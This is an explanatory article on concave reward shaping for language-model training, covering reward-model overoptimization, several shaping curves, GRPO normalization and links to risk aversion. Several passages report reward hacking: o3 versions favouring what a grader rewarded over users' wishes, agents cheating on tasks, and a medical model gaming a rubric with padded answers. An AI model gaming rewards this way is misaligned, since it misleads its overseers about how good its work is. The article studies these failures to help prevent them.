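# Concave reward shaping and pessimism about reward model error

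## Reward models, overoptimization and the question about concave rewards

Concave reward shaping adjusts the scores that steer a language model's training so that raising a low score counts for more than raising a high one. The usual argument for it concerns how a single response is scored. Suppose a chatbot's answer scores very high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness because it explains clearly and completely how to do something dangerous. A second answer does reasonably well on both. If training simply adds the two scores, the answers can tie, so training doesn't favour the second. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a tie between a dangerously harmful answer and an acceptable one.

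A designer might refuse to let a response's helpfulness make up for its harm for several different reasons. People may not trade these qualities off that way, since whoever gets hurt gains little from clear instructions. The designer may distrust a very high helpfulness score because it came from an imperfect network. Or huge scores may disrupt the training algorithm. Each worry leads to the same remedy, a reward curve that flattens at the top, so the remedy's success doesn't by itself show which worry was justified.

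### Fitting a reward model and training against it

The scores come from a reward model, a network that learns from human or AI judgements to rate responses and then stands in for the judges during training. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Annotators look at a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and pick the better one. The formula makes the probability of each choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

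P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Developers fit the network by adjusting its weights to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. A lead of 2.2 points therefore means a 90% chance of winning the comparison, 4.6 points means 99%, and 6.9 points means 99.9%. The lead has no upper limit, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as many points as going from 90% to 99%.

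*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical version of the opening example. It compares a response that beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on each of two dimensions (scored qualities, such as harmlessness) with one whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99. The first response gets 2.2 + 2.2 points and the second gets −0.2 + 4.6, so both total 4.4.

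Wang and colleagues also point out that adding a constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves their differences unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. This doesn't matter if developers use the raw score, but it does if they apply a nonlinear function to it, because the function's slope depends on the score's value. Anyone who shapes a Bradley-Terry reward therefore has to choose a reference point first.

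With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy, π, which is the language model that writes the responses. They rarely maximize the score outright. The standard objective is expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π0, usually the same model as it stood before this stage of training:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

KL, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the price of moving apart. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

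π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Reinforcement learning approximates this policy in practice.

Errors in r also pass through the exponential. Wang and colleagues calculate that with β = 1, a response with a 99.9% chance of beating the reference has its probability multiplied by about 10 relative to one with a 99% chance, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between them. With β = 0.1, a one-point error in the score multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or roughly 22,000.

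Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model and involves no further training. The system draws n responses from π0 and returns the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from π0 is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for n = 1,000. With a single reward model, shaping the reward with an increasing curve doesn't change which response best-of-n returns, because the curve preserves the order of the scores. Shaping can matter only when scores are added together, averaged, weighed against a penalty or used to compute a training update that depends on their size.

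### What happens when optimization goes too far

The reward model's score r is a stand-in for the true reward r*, the quality it is meant to measure. Overoptimization occurs when r keeps rising while r* stalls or falls. Studying it requires some access to r*, and human labels are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labelers, an approach most later work has borrowed.

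They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized against the small models, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked both the small models' scores and the gold model's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gap in size is deliberate, because it imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

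The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the small model's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Roughly, a measures how fast optimization improves quality at first, and b how fast that improvement erodes. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly and peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions at n = 60,000, where they held. Larger reward models had a smaller b. It is a little surprising that a larger policy did not overoptimize more, as the gold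 score peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

If r were r* plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high r would still raise r* on average, by a fraction Var(r*)/(Var(r*) + Var(noise)) of the increase in r. Noise of this kind can't explain the fall in true reward, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true in its training data, and go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

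For concave shaping this is encouraging, up to a point. If the bad errors collect among the high scores, then flattening the high end is aimed at the right place. But one of the paper's sample questions shows the difficulty. The question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and with n = 10 the small reward model picked "A sponge". With n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.897 with the small model and −0.34 with the gold model. With n = 3,000 it picked one about a bore hole, which scored 0.900 and 0.27. Any smooth curve applied to the score has to treat the tornado and the bore hole almost identically, although one is much worse than the other by the gold standard. (The gold model isn't a perfect judge either. It rated a later answer, about a pothole, above the sponge.)

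Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty in one set of reinforcement learning runs, having set it to zero in the others. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to where it began. At a given distance from that starting point, the penalty raised the small model's score but did not measurably change the gold score, so its effect on true quality was like that of stopping training early. The team warns that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, which makes it weak evidence against KL penalties in general.

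Their set-up leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what people want, and it keeps the reward model fixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that when developers retrain the reward model on fresh responses, overoptimization shrinks from round to round, though the improvement levels off after about three rounds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that too much training can leave a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid even without measurable exploitation of the reward.

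Reward hacking, the broader name for exploiting flaws in a reward, remains a problem in 2026. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that, as training went on, versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training increasingly favored what they believed the grader rewarded over what users or developers wanted. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed that agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

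### Concavity and two kinds of uncertainty

A function f is concave if its graph never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points. If f is increasing, its slope never increases as the input rises. Concavity implies Jensen's inequality, E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]), which means that for a random quantity X, the average of f(X) is at most f of the average of X.

Suppose a lottery pays 0 or 100 with equal chances, and f is the square root. The average prize is 50, and √50 is about 7.07. The average of the square roots is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, which is the square root of 25. Someone who values prizes by their square root would therefore swap this lottery for any sure sum above 25, although it pays 50 on average. Economists call this risk aversion. They use the same curve for diminishing returns, which can occur without a lottery. For example, the tenth loaf of bread is worth less to its owner than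 the first.

Whether a concave reward makes a policy cautious about the reward model's mistakes depends on what is random. Suppose a policy writes a response worth 0 half the time and one worth 100 the other half, and the reward model scores both correctly. Square-root shaping gives this policy an average reward of 5, and gives 7.07 to a policy that always writes a response worth 50. The shaping penalizes variation in outcomes here, even though there is no uncertainty about what any response is worth.

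Suppose a single response's true reward is equally likely to be 0 or 100. A reward model that reports the expected reward will output 50, so the shaped score is √50 ≈ 7.1, the same as for a response certain to be worth 50. Shaping the output can't penalize the uncertainty because the output doesn't include it. To penalize this response, the designer would have to take the square root of each possible reward before averaging, which gives 5.

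That second calculation needs a probability distribution over rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) use one in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treating the reward itself as the random variable. They stress that ordinary reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula don't measure uncertainty. An ensemble of reward models trained separately for the same task can provide such a measure. Pessimism in the strict sense means valuing an option below its estimated reward by an amount that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. A curve applied to a single score does that only if high scores happen to be the uncertain ones.

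### Why might concave shaping help?

The first explanation, that shaping guards against reward error, more or less rests on the claim that high rewards are the uncertain ones. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell a response that beats the reference 99% of the time from one that does so 99.9% of the time, and they argue that flattening the reward discourages optimization outside the range where the model is valid. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the high-reward region as more prone to hacking. If this is the main reason shaping works, the benefit should grow as the reward model gets worse and disappear if the learned reward r equals the true reward r*. Methods that measure uncertainty directly should also have an advantage, since they could separate accurate high rewards from mistaken ones, at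 least when the ensemble members disagree about the mistaken ones.

A preference for balance would remain even if the reward model were perfect. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that once a response is satisfactory on one dimension, further gains there should count for less than improving a dimension that is still below an acceptable threshold. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using probability. If "good" means beating the reference, and judgements on the two dimensions are independent, then their balanced response is good on both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For the lopsided response, the probability is 0.45 × 0.99, or about 0.45. The raw scores add up to the same total for both responses, but a designer who wants both qualities at once should prefer the balanced one. On this account, shaping corrects how the scores are combined, and the scores themselves may be accurate.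 Checking whether the benefit disappears with only one dimension would not cleanly test this account, because people can also have diminishing returns within a single quality.

Shaping may also help by making training steadier. Many of these experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, called the critic, to predict future reward. Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards make the critic's targets vary too much to learn well, and that the critic's errors then cause overly aggressive policy updates. They prove that if every per-step reward is smaller than 1 in size, the variance of the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ < 1 is the discount on later rewards. This bound is loose (at γ = 0.99 it allows a variance of 10,000), so evidence for the mechanism has to come from experiments. Its distinctive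 prediction is that the benefit should shrink under algorithms that have no critic, and that a plain cap on the reward should provide much of the benefit, regardless of the reward model's errors or people's views about balance.

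## The concave transformations and what they do to a trained policy

The curves that researchers have proposed for reward scores all flatten as the score rises, but they differ at the extremes. For high scores, some curves approach a ceiling while others keep rising slowly. For very low scores, some impose a penalty proportional to the shortfall, while others impose a much larger one. These differences determine whether a high score on one dimension can still make up for a low score on another, and how hard training pushes a policy toward the highest scores.

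### The log-sigmoid of the centred score

Wang and colleagues start from a goal and work out which curve it requires. Suppose every response is either "good" or not, and let p be the probability that response y to prompt x is good. A reasonable goal is a policy that writes what the reference policy π0 would write, given that the result is good. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives each response a probability proportional to π0(y|x) · p. An exponent then controls how strongly goodness counts:

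π_target(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · p^(1/β)

Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of weight β gives a policy proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(u/β). The two policies are the same if u = log p.

That leaves the problem of getting p from a reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula only predicts comparisons, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response. If the reference response scores r_ref, then p = σ(r − r_ref), and the shaped reward is

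u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Far below the reference, this curve is almost a straight line with slope 1. Above the reference, it flattens toward a ceiling of zero. The slope at any point equals 1 − p, the chance that the reference would win the comparison. A small increase in raw score therefore raises the transformed reward by half as much when the response ties with the reference, and by a hundredth as much when it already wins 99% of the time.

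Shaping has a large effect on the policy at the top of the scale and little at the bottom. With β = 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its relative probability by about 10 under raw scores, but only by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01, after shaping. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies it by 11 under raw scores and by 10 after shaping. Weaker KL penalties widen the gap at the top, because every factor is raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, the step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the relative probability by about 11 billion under raw scores and by 1.09 after shaping.

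An increasing concave transformation changes the gaps between scores but not the order of the responses. It therefore affects a KL-regularized policy, which depends on those gaps, but not best-of-n with a single score, which uses only the order.

Because p can't exceed 1, training can favour a perfect response over one that ties with the reference by a factor of at most 2^(1/β), whereas raw scores have no such limit. The limit rises as β falls (it is 1,024 at β = 0.1), so the log-sigmoid delays the policy's concentration on the highest-scoring response but doesn't prevent it. As the penalty vanishes, the optimal policy concentrates there with either reward. Wang and colleagues had to use smaller values of β with the shaped reward to reach the same KL divergence as with the raw one, since a policy gains little by moving further once its reward has saturated. Comparing the two policies at equal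 β would therefore be misleading, as the shaped policy would also have moved less.

The effect of shaping depends on the reference reward, r_ref. Take two responses that score 2 and 4, with β = 1. If r_ref is 10, both lie on the straight part of the curve, and the better one gains a factor of 7.4, the same as without shaping. If r_ref is 0, the factor is 1.11. If r_ref is −5, it is 1.0008, so training barely favors the better response. Shaping is therefore useless when r_ref is too high, but setting it too low makes the reward saturate while responses are still poor.

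Wang and colleagues recommend a response that is good, that the model can produce, and whose score is in a range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. Their default is the 85th percentile of scores from the starting model. To estimate it for helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained a predictor of the mean and spread of the scores. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that", which is an acceptable reply to a dangerous question.

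### Adding dimensions as a logical AND

With several dimensions, the goal becomes a response that is good on all of them. The required reward is then the log of the probability that every judgement comes out "good". Separate reward models can't supply this probability, because each one describes a single dimension and says nothing about how the judgements go together. Wang and colleagues therefore assume conditional independence: once the prompt and the response are fixed, the judgement on one dimension tells us nothing further about the judgement on another. (Helpfulness and harmlessness may still be correlated across responses.) Under this assumption the probabilities multiply, so their logs add:

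u = Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢ_ref)

The sum of the shaped rewards thus acts as a logical AND. Training on the raw sum doesn't change the relative probability of the introduction's balanced response (0.9 on both dimensions) and lopsided response (0.45 and 0.99), because their raw rewards have the same total. Training on the shaped sum with β = 1 favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. With β = 0.1 the factor is nearly 400. Best-of-n also changes in this case, because shaping is applied to each reward before the addition and can reorder the totals.

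The independence assumption does not matter much in this example. However the two judgements depend on each other, the chance of being good on both dimensions is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one. The assumption matters a great deal when there are many dimensions. If a response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of ten dimensions, independence implies a 0.35 chance of being good on all ten, but the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. If two of the reward models measure nearly the same quality, the sum also counts that quality twice.

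Wang and colleagues add the shaped rewards without weights and use the reference points to balance the dimensions instead. Lowering the reference for one dimension makes its reward saturate sooner, so training then depends more on the others. In their reinforcement learning runs on both dimensions, they set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile.

### Curves from economics and loss aversion

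Maura-Rivero and colleagues took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a utility function that always rises with consumption but at a falling rate, with a slope that becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero and vanishes as consumption grows without limit. Their transformation has a threshold c, a slope k below it and a curvature ρ above it:

f(r) = k(r − c) for r ≤ c

f(r) = [(r − c + 1)^(1−ρ) − 1]/(1 − ρ) for r > c

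When ρ = 1, the second line becomes log(r − c + 1). They chose k = 2, c = 0 and ρ = 1 with a small grid search, so the function they used is 2r for negative scores and log(1 + r) for positive ones. It follows the Inada conditions only loosely, since its slope stays at 2 for all negative scores.

A logarithm has no upper bound, but it slows the exponential growth of a response's relative probability under the optimal KL-regularized policy. For positive scores, exp(log(1 + r)/β) equals (1 + r)^(1/β). At the KL weight of 0.2 used by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, raising a score from 4 to 9 would multiply the relative probability by 2⁵ = 32, compared with about 72 billion for the raw score. Below the threshold, the transformation amplifies score differences, so each lost point divides the relative probability by about 22,000, compared with about 150 for the raw score.

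In their main experiment they shaped only the harmlessness score and left helpfulness raw, so two points of helpfulness can still offset the loss of one point of harmlessness. They also used a single threshold for every prompt, which they consider more principled and scalable than a reference that varies with the prompt. That view is hard to reconcile with Bradley-Terry training, which leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores undetermined, so that a score of 0 could mean a fine response to one prompt and a bad response to another.

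A third curve comes from work on reinforcement learning agents with several objectives. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed "split-function exp-log loss aversion", or SFELLA:

f(x) = log(x + 1) for x > 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) for x ≤ 0

Gains follow a logarithm and losses grow exponentially, so a score of −3 becomes about −19. The two pieces meet at zero with a slope of 1. An earlier proposal used a negative exponential for both gains and losses, which caps the reward for gains. Smith and colleagues chose the logarithm so that large gains would still have some weight.

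The SFELLA function was tested in small gridworlds. In one, an agent carries bottles along a corridor from a source to a destination. If it carries two at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each tile in between, and dropped bottles break. The agent has a performance objective for deliveries and an alignment objective for keeping the floor clear. In 100 runs of 5,000 episodes each, the SFELLA agent learned faster than one that first brings the alignment score up to a fixed threshold before pursuing deliveries.

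This is probably because the threshold agent gets no useful signal about deliveries until it is safe enough, while a smooth curve always gives some signal about both deliveries and safety. In later experiments by the same team, SFELLA's advantage in the bottle task disappeared when they rounded its inputs into coarse steps, which supports this explanation. However, SFELLA did poorly in a box-pushing puzzle, and changing the scale of the alignment reward gave mixed results. In another gridworld, where agents had to balance food, water and gold, raising the value of gold sixteenfold led the SFELLA agent to spend 258 of 5,000 steps on gold, compared with 40 for an agent with the capped exponential.

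Smith and colleagues suggest that keeping any one objective from dominating may also protect against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The gridworlds offer little evidence about this because their rewards come directly from the rules of the environment, not from a learned reward model that could be wrong.

### Minimums and products

The hard minimum gives a response the score of its worst dimension, so improving any other dimension earns nothing. The soft minimum is gentler:

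−τ log[(1/K) Σᵢ exp(−rᵢ/τ)]

K is the number of dimensions. For scores of 0 and 3, the lower score gets 95% of the slope when τ = 1 and 57% when τ = 10. The function approaches the hard minimum as τ shrinks and the plain average as τ grows.

At τ = 1, the soft minimum ranks responses in the same order as a sum of capped exponentials, 1 − exp(−rᵢ), because both depend only on the sum of exp(−rᵢ). Best-of-n would therefore return the same response with either. KL-regularized training would produce different policies, because as one score becomes very low, the soft minimum falls roughly linearly while the sum of capped exponentials falls exponentially.

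If a response starts exactly at the threshold (zero) on two dimensions and one score drops by 3 points, the amount the other must rise to restore the original total shows how much compensation each method allows.

| Method | Cost of the 3-point drop | Most the other score can give back | Rise needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 3 | no limit | 3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 2.4 | 0.7 | impossible |
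| Inada curve on both dimensions | 6 | no limit | about 400 |
| SFELLA | 19 | no limit | about 190 million |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 2.4 | 0.05 | impossible |

The log-sigmoid's upper bound matters more than the steepness of its penalty. The log-sigmoid penalizes the drop less than the raw sum does, but because of the bound, no amount of extra helpfulness can make up for the drop.

*C-MORAL* (2026), a method for training language models to improve molecules, replaces the average with a geometric mean or a soft minimum because a weighted sum can miss balanced compromises. Suppose the achievable pairs of scores are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Whatever the weights, a weighted sum is highest at one of the extremes, because (4, 4) falls below the straight line between them. The minimum and the geometric mean are both highest at (4, 4).

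Multiplying scores that lie between 0 and 1 is the simplest way to stop a high score from making up for a low one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5. The reward is h · s, where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety policy. A severe violation has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. At s = 0.2, raising h by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the reward. A bare refusal also earns little because its h is low, but safe alternatives and well-explained refusals get a higher h, so the model can score well on a request it shouldn't fulfil.

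In a controlled comparison, this training made answers to dual-use questions safer than refusal training did. The two versions also differed in their fine-tuning examples, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the product.

The log-sigmoid sum is the log of a product of probabilities, so it ranks responses in the same order as the product but rewards improvements differently. Raising the chance of being good from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product and 2.3 to its log, so the log gives much more reward for improving terrible responses. A product is linear in each score, with no diminishing returns, and with two scores, doubling both quadruples it, so it isn't concave. Its K-th root, the geometric mean, is concave.

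### How recent systems combine rewards

Much current training replaces a single reward model with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a language model judge applies to each response. The verdicts are still usually combined in a weighted sum. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares such a sum with having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score.

Equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a judge's score for a criterion rises when a response actually satisfies it. The scores were log-odds of "yes" against "no", and the rise averaged 22 points but varied widely between criteria. Passing scores this large through σ turns most of them into almost exactly 0 or 1, which loses the degrees of confidence. Equalizing the criteria reduced the share of groups that the judge ranked entirely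 correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even with the true labels available. Fan and colleagues instead clip each criterion at the typical low and high scores of the current group of responses, so that the reward saturates at both ends.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that adding scores together can do harm. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric verdicts as the reward. Its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and in one emergency the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. Each criterion added a fixed amount to the reward however hard it was to meet, so the model could gain more from easy additions than from getting the main decision right.

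The team then sorted the same criteria, word for word, into groups that count only if every criterion in the group holds. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward for making criterion i more likely is

(the group's share of the weight) × Π pⱼ

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. With two other criteria that each hold 90% of the time, improving the third earns 81% of the group's share. If each holds only 10% of the time, it earns 1%. This change alone raised the physician-criteria score from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single description, with a clause listing conditions that void it, brought the score to 36.8.

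That is still well below the untrained model, partly because the group scores are still summed. Strict conjunction doesn't seem essential, since partial credit within groups gave 36.3 and a single overall score from the judge gave 36.7. So the result is stronger evidence against scoring every criterion separately than for any particular curve. It also fits two of the explanations for concave shaping. Medical care may require certain criteria to be met together, but the checklist also didn't measure whether the important advice was easy to find, which physicians cared about, and summing the scores made that omission easy to exploit.

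Another common approach is gating, which gives a reward only if a more important condition holds. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. Brevity was much easier to learn, and cutting its weight from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the length limit. Giving the brevity reward only for correct answers had a larger effect. With their own training algorithm, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics test, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

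*CARE* (2026) multiplies its rubric score by a set of pass-or-fail checks against reward hacking, so failing any check makes the reward zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, takes a weighted geometric mean of its scores and puts a small floor under each so that one zero doesn't make the whole mean zero. *Focal Reward* (2026) shifts weight toward criteria with room left to improve, as a concave curve does through its slope. This requires the judge's absolute scores, because differences between pairs of responses don't show how close a criterion is to its limit.

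In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine gating with the reverse of concave shaping. They set the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. They also stretch scores that bunch together near the top, because a text with one transcription error and a text with ten can both score above 0.9. The bunching arises mostly in scores that a program computes by exact comparison, where small differences near the top are real. Flattening those scores would discard good information, as one would expect if the case for flattening rests on high scores being unreliable.

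### What group normalization does to the curve

Many of these systems train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and gives each one an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, which undoes much of the concave curve's intended effect. The curve is meant to concentrate training on prompts where the responses are bad. For three responses that score 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference, the best and worst differ by only 0.006 after log-sigmoid shaping. For three that score 5, 6 and 7 points below it, the difference is 1.99, more than 300 times as large. But the normalized advantages are −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00 for the strong group and −1.22, 0.00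 and 1.22 for the weak one, so training pushes about equally hard on both.

Normalization preserves some of the curvature in the spacing of rewards within a group, as the middle response in the strong group shows. With only two responses, this is lost too, because normalization keeps only the sign of their difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The AND effect is more robust because the curve is applied before the rewards are added, so it still determines which response in the group scores highest.

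Saturation can also make the noise worse. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges tiny differences to a size of about one, which is harmful when rewards are noisy and close together. With a Bradley-Terry reward, removing the division improved both quality and diversity. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound, in which the noise in a prompt's training update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. A concave curve squeezes high scores together, so under GRPO it can magnify the errors it was supposed to suppress.

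A ceiling on the reward does not stop a bonus from dominating the advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that even a bonus confined to a small range can do so if it accounts for most of the reward variation within a group, for example when every attempt at the task fails.

The division also changes the shape of the objective. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives that GRPO with large groups maximizes the average over prompts of 2·arcsin(√q), where q is the success rate on a prompt. The slope of this function is 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. A small improvement at 99% therefore counts about five times as much as the same improvement at 50%, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

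Liu and colleagues solve a different problem by normalizing each dimension separately before adding them. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, ordinary GRPO assigns the same advantages to totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2), although the second pair differs on both rewards. Separate normalization gives the two pairs different advantages. But *MO-GRPO* (2025), which also normalizes each reward separately, includes a proof that the resulting advantages don't change when a reward is multiplied by a positive constant or shifted. If every response in a group is already very helpful, a concave curve shrinks the differences in helpfulness so that differences in harmlessness can determine the ranking. Separate normalization restores the helpfulness differences to full size, which removes most of the AND effect.

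Dropping the division preserves the curve but carries some risk. When Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task with two rewards, the model learned to make correct calls, but 0% of its test outputs were in the required format.

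## When a concave reward amounts to pessimism, and when it does not

The introduction's square-root example showed that a concave curve penalizes uncertainty about the true reward only if the designer applies it to each possible reward and then averages the results. Shaping usually applies the curve to a single score instead, and the two procedures can rank responses differently even with the same curve.

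### How averaging over a curve penalizes uncertainty

Let R be the unknown true reward of a response, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and let u be an increasing concave function. The certainty equivalent, CE, is the sure reward that the designer would value as much as the uncertain one, so u(CE) = E[u(R)]. The textbook chapter *13.4 Risk Aversion* finds it by approximating both sides near μ:

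u(CE) ≈ u(μ) + u'(μ)(CE − μ)

E[u(R)] ≈ u(μ) + ½u''(μ)s²

The second line has no term in u'(μ) because deviations from the mean average to zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

CE ≈ μ − ½A·s², where A = −u''(μ)/u'(μ)

Economists call A the Arrow-Pratt measure of risk aversion. It compares how sharply the curve bends with how steeply it rises. The approximation is accurate only when s is small. For the lottery in the introduction, which pays 0 or 100, the square root has A = 0.01 at the mean. The formula then gives 37.5, but the exact answer is 25.

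The curves from the previous section differ widely in A. For the log-sigmoid, A equals the probability that the response beats the reference, so the penalty is close to zero for bad responses and approaches ½s² for very good ones. For log(1 + r), A is 1/(1 + r), which falls from 1 at a score of 0 to 0.1 at a score of 9. A designer who averaged this logarithm over an uncertain reward would therefore be least cautious about the highest scores, which is the opposite of what is needed if the errors are there.

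With the exponential utility u(r) = −exp(−r/τ), A is 1/τ at every score. If R is also Gaussian, then E[exp(−R/τ)] = exp(−μ/τ + s²/(2τ²)), and the certainty equivalent is exact:

CE = −τ log E[exp(−R/τ)] = μ − s²/(2τ)

When R takes K equally likely values, the middle expression is the soft minimum of those values.

### The same formula as a worst case

Hahami and colleagues reach this expression by imagining an adversary. The designer believes that the reward follows a distribution P. The adversary can replace P with any other distribution Q but pays τ · KL(Q ‖ P) for doing so. A cautious designer values the response at the lowest total the adversary can reach:

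min over Q of E_Q[r] + τ KL(Q ‖ P)

To solve this, let C = E_P[exp(−r/τ)] and let Q*(r) = P(r) · exp(−r/τ)/C, which is P with extra weight on low rewards. For any Q, the total equals

−τ log C + τ KL(Q ‖ Q*)

The KL term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the worst case is −τ log C, which is again the exponential certainty equivalent. A designer who guards against a limited adversary therefore assigns each response the same value as one who averages an exponential utility.

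Three common rules for combining an ensemble follow from the formula. The soft minimum approaches the mean of the members' scores when τ is so large that the adversary changes almost nothing, and it approaches the lowest score when τ is close to zero. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the usual reason for choosing the lowest score, that it protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. The third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. It is exact for Gaussian uncertainty and drops the higher-order terms otherwise.

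The terms that the variance rule drops can matter. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and two score it at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56. With τ = 1, the exact value is 0.54 and the variance rule gives 0.92, so the rule is not cautious enough. With τ = 0.25, the exact value is −0.60 and the rule gives −2.92, far below the lowest of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because a few members are not enough to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

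They also set the adversary's penalty weight, τ, equal to β, the weight of the policy's KL penalty, "for simplicity". This is partly reasonable, since a developer who lowers β lets the policy move further and probably needs more caution. But β describes how far the policy may move, while τ describes how much the designer trusts the reward model, and Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

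The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had proposed the same exponential criterion for people who don't fully trust their own model of the world. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved that averaging any utility other than an exponential or a straight line in this way does not amount to a worst case against a penalized adversary, whatever the penalty function. This is because raising every possible reward by a constant k must raise the worst case by exactly k, and only exponential and straight-line utilities have this property. So averaging a log-sigmoid over an ensemble is cautious, but it doesn't amount to a worst case against any such adversary.

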